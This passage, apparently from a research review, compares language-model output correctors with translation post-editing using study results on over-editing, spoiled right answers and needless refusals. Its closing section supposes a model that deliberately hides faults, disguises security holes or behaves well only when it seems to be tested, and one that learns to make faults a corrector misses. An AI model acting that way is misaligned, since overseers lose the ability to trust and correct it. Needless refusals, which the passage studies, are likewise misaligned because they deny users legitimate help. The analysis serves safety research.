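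A corrector that relies on its own knowledge can't fix a false statement if that knowledge contains the same error. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives its corrector access to a search engine. A prompted language model writes questions about the claims in a draft, and the system searches the web for passages that answer them. The model then checks whether each passage contradicts the draft and, if so, revises the draft to agree with it. For the answer about the drain, the system might generate a question about whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, find a page that warns about toxic gas, and change the answer's advice.

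Gao and colleagues scored how much of the revised text the evidence supported, and separately how well the revision preserved the original. Part of the preservation score is

preservation = 1 – (character edits ÷ length of the original)

with a minimum of zero. If a revision changes 20 characters in a 200-character answer, it scores 0.9. Human raters also judged whether the revision kept the original's intent. A corrector could otherwise get full marks for evidence by throwing the answer away and copying out a web page.

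RARR made the answers better supported and preserved much more of the original than earlier editing models did. Its preservation score penalizes every change, including necessary ones, so it has to be read with the evidence score. Aligner's evaluation did not measure preservation. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares a newer method of this kind with RARR.

### Correctors since Aligner

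Aligner can't start correcting until the base system has finished its answer. Stream Aligner corrects one sentence at a time. The base system writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the base system continues from the result. An early correction can therefore influence the rest of the answer, and the user sees the first words about ten times sooner than with Aligner.

Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, report that a 2-billion-parameter version improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%. The original Aligner had managed 21.3% and 7.2%. But these figures come from the seventh round of correction, and the results varied greatly from one round to the next:

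| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +70.9 | –32.7 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 4 | +73.4 | –23.1 |
| 6 | +51.0 | –12.0 |
| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |

Lou and colleagues blame unstable evaluation for the swings. The harmlessness score was much lower after six or eight rounds than after seven, so the headline seven-round figure is weak evidence of a safety gain. The mathematics results are steadier. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B and by 11.3 points for Llama 3 8B.

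NVIDIA split the work between two models, one that comments on the draft and one that edits it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, trained the editor on about 14,500 answers that people had revised in response to other people's comments. They left out answers that most annotators considered perfect or useless, because perfect answers can't be improved much and useless ones need a complete rewrite. The organisers of the translation contests had reached a similar view about which drafts are worth editing.

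At first the editor copied about 30% of the answers word for word, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Wang and colleagues trained it to stop doing this, using reinforcement learning that favoured good edits over both bad edits and unchanged copies. Aligner, by contrast, had added training in copying.

The gains again depended on the base system. On Arena Hard, which uses an automatic judge to score answers to difficult user requests, commenting and editing raised Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. NVIDIA's stronger Nemotron 70B rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. An editor that worked without comments, as Aligner does, scored 84.5 with Nemotron, slightly below the unedited answers. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, the same editor raised Nemotron's score from 57.6 to 67.4.

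Wang and colleagues raised Nemotron's score to 92.7 by using more computation. They generated eight answers to each request and up to 16 useful comments on each answer, then selected the best revision. Picking the best of 16 unedited answers had already brought the score to 88.5. In a small human test of the full system, annotators rated 16 answers better than Nemotron's own, 7 worse and 21 about the same. That is an edit precision of 70%, but with so few answers the difference could be due to chance.

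IBM's latest corrector adds a step that decides whether an answer needs correcting. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained a router that labels each answer as harmless or as one of six kinds of harm, such as violence or social bias. It sends a harmful answer to a corrector for that kind of harm and a harmless one to the user unchanged. The router and correctors are small add-ons to the base model and reuse its stored computations, which saves time in long conversations. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work with a black-box system.

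The router matched the labels with an F1 score above 80%, but those labels came from another IBM model rather than from people. The correctors did about as well as the same base models told to remove the harm without further training. The training data may be one reason. The "correction" in each triplet was a separate safe answer to the same question, so the correctors learned from the same kind of mismatched pairs as translation post-editors trained on independent translations.

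There is little evidence beyond these studies. The IBM evaluation appears to be the only published independent test of Aligner, and no published work seems to use a separately trained alignment corrector with current frontier models. The strongest base systems in these experiments, GPT-4 Turbo and Nemotron 70B, are now well behind the best current models.

### Training the base model on corrected answers

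Anthropic used correction to produce training data rather than to edit answers for users. *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with a model trained to be helpful and gives it harmful requests. The model answers, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers teaches the model to give safer answers straight away. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices guide reinforcement learning.

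This method required no human labels of harmlessness. Revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a criticism first than when it rewrote directly. Crowd workers judged the final models to be as good as or better than models trained on human feedback about harm. Users benefit without a second model having to run, but the developer needs access to the model's weights.

Ji and colleagues reused Aligner's corrections in a similar way. They trained models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on them and tried three methods: imitating the corrections, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a model to score answers and then trains the base model to earn high scores. In this case the preferences came from Aligner, with each correction counted as better than its draft. These are the average changes on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

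| Model trained | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | imitation | +14.0 | +63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | –38.9 | +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | –51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | imitation | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | –9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | imitation | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Every method made the models much safer, but only imitation made all of them more helpful. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses in helpfulness to cautious answers with little information. In a separate experiment, they repeated the cycle three times with Alpaca2-7B, correcting new answers from the current model in each round. Safety improved and helpfulness rose every time, whereas the usual training data improved only helpfulness. These were weak models with little or no safety training, so the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

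NVIDIA's results suggest that a stronger model can also benefit from training on corrected answers. Training Nemotron 70B on edited versions of its own answers raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4, with no corrector running afterwards. This gain was slightly larger than the gain from one round of commenting and editing, but the training answers came from the full system, which uses much more compute.

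Corrected answers aren't always better training data than other good answers. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one field starts to misbehave in others. The starting models had learned from wrong medical answers and misbehaved in 28.5% of tests. Further training on corrected answers to the same questions reduced this rate by the same amount as training on an equal number of correct answers to other medical questions. Quality on the task itself was only 2.3 points higher with the corrections, and with either set it remained more than ten points below its original level.

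## Do language model correctors fail in the same ways?

The evidence is clear that language model correctors, like post-editors, spoil answers that were already right. It is mixed on whether gains shrink as the base model improves, whether over-editing turns good answers into needless refusals, and whether the success of correction depends on outside information.

Most of this evidence comes from self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer. A separate corrector such as Aligner may behave differently. The tests also mainly cover mathematics, science and programming, where researchers can mark each answer right or wrong and count how many answers a revision changed.

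### Do gains shrink as the base model improves?

The evidence is mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revisit their answers without any new information. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after. SAT problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and the table covers only those without multiple choice. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions, and the table covers only the multiple-choice ones.

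| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3, or 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

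Gemini Pro was the strongest model on every test and gained the fewest points, as the strongest systems do in translation. But a model that starts at 97% can't gain more than three points. Measured by the share of error removed, Gemini Pro did best on SAT, where it removed all of its error and Mistral removed less than half. On BBEH, Gemini Pro removed 7% of its error, more than Claude Haiku (4%) but less than DeepSeek (18%).

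A test of newer models contradicts the translation pattern more clearly. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 frontier models engineering problems, each a choice between four designs for a system that runs language models. A simulator recommended one design, but the researchers had planted an error in it. The recommended design was still the best choice in half the problems. After each model chose a design, the researchers asked it to review its choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered.

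The table shows the results for six models, each with 174 choices (58 problems, three attempts each), and the total for all 13:

| Model | Right at first | Fixed in review | Spoiled in review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
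| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 2 | 0 | 89 |
| All 13 models | 1,307 | 179 | 50 | 1,436 |

GPT-6 Astra had the fewest errors, 21, but fixed 14 of them, by far the largest share of any model. Grok 4.5 had 87 errors and fixed two. In self-correction, a stronger base model is also a stronger corrector, so it can make fewer errors and still fix a larger share of them, whereas in the translation contests the drafts could improve while the correctors stayed much the same.

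Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports the opposite pattern for three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and fixed only 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 got 66% right and fixed 45 of 168 (27%). Li suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to fix than slips in arithmetic. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

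Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also leave less for a later corrector to fix because they have already recovered from some mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes planting errors in the written reasoning of R1 models on school mathematics. The final answer was right in 55% to 78% of cases, even though the planted error was still in the reasoning.

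The gains can disappear when the base model makes almost no errors. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that correction slightly lowered frontier models' accuracy on physical constants, which was already near 100%.

On open-ended tasks, a stronger model has sometimes gained more from correction. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints results from Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text. On a dialogue task, GPT-4's revised replies scored 74.6 and its first replies 25.4, while ChatGPT's scored 59.9 and 40.1. Each pair adds up to 100, so these seem to be shares of head-to-head comparisons. Ji and colleagues also found that Aligner produced larger safety gains for GPT-4 than for Llama2-70B-Chat.

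### Do correctors spoil right answers?

In a 2023 experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the review corrected at most nine answers and made between eight and 17 right answers wrong. When Huang and colleagues used the known solutions to limit the revisions to wrong answers, the number of right answers rose to 195. GPT-4 could therefore fix some of its errors, but it couldn't reliably tell which answers needed fixing.

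*MatSciBench* (2025) reports that self-correction improved 233 answers to materials science questions and worsened 342 across five models without extended reasoning, an edit precision of 41%. In about 70% of the worsened answers, the model had criticised a fault that wasn't there. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by 2.6%, compared with 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, much as the subtitle post-editor did most harm to the best drafts.

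Newer models do better on average, but they still spoil some answers. The 13 models in the simulator test fixed 179 choices and spoiled 50, an edit precision of 78%. GPT-5.6 Terra spoiled almost as many choices as it fixed, for a precision of 53%. Hwang and colleagues warn that the review changed several things at once. The models had more time and could open files they had skipped, and the request itself may have made them doubt a good choice.

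The damage also depends on how easily a model can check its answer. On SAT, where checking is simple, the five models Stav and colleagues tested changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 10.6% of all answers and spoiled 9.3%. Only 34.2% had been right at first, so it spoiled more than a quarter of its right answers. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

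Correctors outside translation can also change nearly everything. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved, so the problem was limited to one model on one task.

Asking a model to look for faults can increase both helpful and harmful changes. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code before choosing a design. It then identified the planted error in 166 of 174 cases, up from 112. It chose the right design more often when the recommendation was wrong (59 of 87 cases, up from 34), but less often when the recommendation was sound (60 cases, down from 76).

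Models did better in two smaller tests with a different review prompt, which told them to compare how a flaw affected each design and not to drop a recommendation merely because a flaw existed. When the recommendation was sound, the number of correct choices rose from 53 to 59 out of 60 in one test and from 55 to 60 in the other. Models also got two more of the other problems right in each test. GPT-5.2's needless edits to Sinhala were harder to prevent, perhaps because a request for "minimal" editing is vaguer.

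Reasoning models also correct themselves before they answer, sometimes unnecessarily. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), 22% to 35% of self-corrections began without any explicit sign of an error, and some of these changed reasoning that was already right. The paper still describes correcting without such a sign as useful, because it can uncover errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. But *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some training methods produced frequent corrections and poor final accuracy.

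### Do good answers turn into needless refusals?

The evidence on refusals is mixed, and nobody appears to have tested whether correctors add needless hedging. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as rejecting harmless requests that look unsafe, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", and notes that safety training often causes it. Such a refusal resembles an over-edited translation, because caution has replaced something the user wanted.

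Making a model more cautious can increase needless refusals. *Steer2Edit* (2026) tests steering LLaMA-2-7B-Chat towards safety by changing its internal activity as it generates text. The strongest steering raised the model's safety score from 49.9% to 80.1%, but it also raised the refusal rate on about 1,000 harmless requests from 60.1% to 76.0%. A more targeted change to the model reached 88.1% safety with 66.4% refusals. The trade-off therefore depends on the method, though neither method revises a finished answer.

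Only one published study appears to count refusals before and after a correction step. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, tested a system that works like this:

1. The base model answers the request.
2. Fixed rules estimate whether the request is harmful. If no rule applies, a small classifier makes the estimate from the base model's internal state.
3. If a request seems harmful and the model answered it, a standard refusal replaces the answer.
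4. If a request seems harmless and the model refused it, the model tries again with extra guidance.
5. In all other cases, the first answer stays.

The system therefore replaces answers instead of editing them, and it doesn't work with a black-box model. The table shows results for three small models, in percent. OR-Bench and XSTest contain harmless requests that look risky, while Do-Not-Answer contains questions that a model should refuse.

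| Model | Needless refusals, OR-Bench | Needless refusals, XSTest | Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | Dangerous answers, Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 → 24 | 12 → 15 | 63 → 86 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 → 8 | 4 → 14 | 50 → 94 | 3 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 → 46 | 7 → 13 | 55 → 92 | 0 → 0 |

Needless refusals rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. Only the fall for Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench and the rise for Llama on XSTest were statistically significant.

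The system left 88% to 99% of good answers to harmless requests unchanged. But Llama had already answered 96 of the 100 XSTest requests, so even a small error rate added several refusals, and there were only four refusals to undo. A post-editor has the same problem with mostly flawless drafts.

The last two columns suggest another kind of over-editing. On Do-Not-Answer, refusals rose by 23 to 44 percentage points. Automatic judges had found hardly any dangerous answers before correction, so most of the new refusals must have replaced answers that the judges considered safe. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the correction helped much more, cutting Llama's dangerous answers from 29% to 2%.

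The published tests of Aligner don't settle the question for correctors that edit text. IBM's researchers measured how often Aligner rewrote safe answers, but not how often it turned them into refusals or added unneeded warnings. A direct test would give Aligner good answers to harmless requests and have people count those changes.

### Does outside information decide whether correction works?

Outside information often helps, but a model can sometimes improve without it and sometimes fails to use it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case in which prompting a model to criticise itself had worked on general tasks. Correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, and on some tasks unusually suited to it.

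The SAT results fit that last exception, because a model can check a proposed solution against the formula without help. The study's gains on other tests were smaller but are harder to reconcile with the survey.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* separates finding an error from repairing it. A checker flags doubtful claims, and the model then corrects them. Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong at first, *d* the chance that the checker flags a wrong claim, and *p* the chance that the repair then succeeds. Let *a* be the chance that it flags a right claim and *b* the chance that the model then spoils it. The share of wrong claims afterwards is

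e(1 – dp) + (1 – e)ab

With invented values of 50% for *d*, 90% for *p*, 5% for *a* and 50% for *b*, correction lowers the error rate from 20% to 13%. If the error rate started at 1%, the same checker and model would raise it to about 3%.

In the experiments, repairs succeeded 80% to 97% of the time, but the checker caught anywhere from 19% to 94% of errors, so finding errors was the main difficulty. Repairs worked so well because the checker also supplied reference information. When it only flagged an error, accuracy didn't improve, because the model had never learned the obscure facts it needed. Perfect error labels likewise helped post-editors only a little.

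Even with detailed feedback, models don't always correct their errors. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use software tools while following complex rules, and a program explains each violation. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, the highest rate, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving their programs over several rounds of feedback, while other models soon levelled off. They often fixed invalid code and crashes quickly but had difficulty fixing faulty logic.

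Outside information can also be wrong. Reitich gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems, then let each see the other's worked solutions and answer again:

| Model answering | Solutions from | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% → 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% → 85.2% |

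Llama was much better than Mistral at these problems, so Mistral's solutions mostly misled it. In a programming test, adding material written by another model increased the number of working programs broken by revision from 28 to 100, out of 357.

Li's models had a similar problem with their own hints. After a model had tried to locate the mistake in its solution, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. (Li writes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight out of 30.)

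A second model may help simply because the draft isn't its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 open models on identical errors, placed either in someone else's text or in the model's own output. The models reliably corrected the errors in others' text but often missed the same ones in their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. This is a reason to use a separate corrector, or at least to present a draft as someone else's work.

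The blind spot differs somewhat from the self-preference found in language model judges, which favour familiar answers. The study doesn't test whether a corrector also overlooks more errors in drafts from its own model family, though that would be useful to know.

### Where the comparison breaks

An open question often gives a corrector much less to check against than a source text does. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each type of BBEH problem. Self-correction helped more on the types that were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. It helped little or not at all on film recommendations, where there is hardly anything to check. Advice about a family quarrel is closer to a film recommendation than to a logical formula, so results from translation may make correcting such answers look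 easier than it is.

Small edits are also a safer goal in translation than in correcting language model outputs. A post-editor should normally keep most of a draft translation, but a plan for robbing a casino may contain nothing worth keeping. A corrector would be right to replace 300 words of instructions with a ten-word refusal, but a penalty on new words or a score for preserving the original would count against that edit. A needless refusal also has to be replaced, since a few changes can't turn it into a useful answer.

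### What if one missed answer outweighs many needless edits?

The earlier break-even sum gave a repaired draft and a damaged one equal weight, and Reitich derives an equivalent condition. For safety, one dangerous answer may matter far more than a needless warning. Let *q* now be the share of answers that are safe, *r* the chance of repairing a dangerous one and *f* the chance of making a safe one needlessly worse. If a dangerous answer does *k* times as much harm as a needless edit, the corrector helps only if

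f < k × r(1 – q) ÷ q

With *r* at 0.3, the highest tolerable values of *f* are:

| Harm of a dangerous answer (k) | 99% of answers safe | 99.9% of answers safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 0.30 |

If *k* = 100 and 99% of answers are safe, a corrector could needlessly worsen almost a third of the safe answers and still be worth using. An edit precision far below 50% could therefore be acceptable.

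But this allowance covers only minor damage. A corrector can also make a safe answer dangerous. Chang and colleagues show a case in which an earlier method for adjusting refusals turned a refusal to help rob a casino into a step-by-step guide. If *g* is the chance of such a change, the condition becomes

f < k × [r(1 – q) ÷ q – g]

High stakes can justify a corrector that is needlessly cautious, but not one that introduces new dangers too often. If *g* is larger than r(1 – q) ÷ q, the right-hand side is negative and no value of *k* can justify the corrector. When 99% of answers are safe, that limit is 0.003, as strict as in the original calculation.

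Chang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B give a rough idea of *k* in practice. Correction cut dangerous answers from about 14% to 1% of the harmful requests and raised needless refusals from 4% to 10% of the harmless ones. If *h* is the share of users' requests that are harmful, the correction is worthwhile only if

k > 0.06(1 – h) ÷ 0.13h

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a dangerous answer has to be at least 460 times as bad as a needless refusal for the system to be worth using. That figure uses the 6% rate measured on harmless requests that were chosen because they look risky. On 4,472 ordinary science and mathematics questions, the system changed only five of Llama's answers, or 0.11%. Using that rate instead lowers the required *k* from 460 to about 9. Whether the system is worth using therefore depends heavily on what users ask and on how much worse people think a dangerous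 answer is than a needless refusal.

### Faults that a model hides

Translation errors are accidental, since a translation system has no aim that an undetected error would serve. A post-editor's results on one set of drafts are therefore a reasonable guide to its results on similar ones. That would not hold for a language model that deliberately hid its faults, for instance by disguising a security hole as ordinary code or by behaving well whenever it seemed to be under test. A repair rate measured on accidental errors would then be too optimistic, perhaps especially for the most harmful faults.

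Training the base model with a corrector could make this worse. If developers reward the model for answers that the corrector doesn't change, it may learn to avoid faults or to produce faults that the corrector misses. Reading the model's reasoning might help, but the planted-error experiment shows that the written steps don't always match the final answer. No base system in the translation contests had an incentive to deceive its post-editor, so the results don't show how a corrector would handle one that did.
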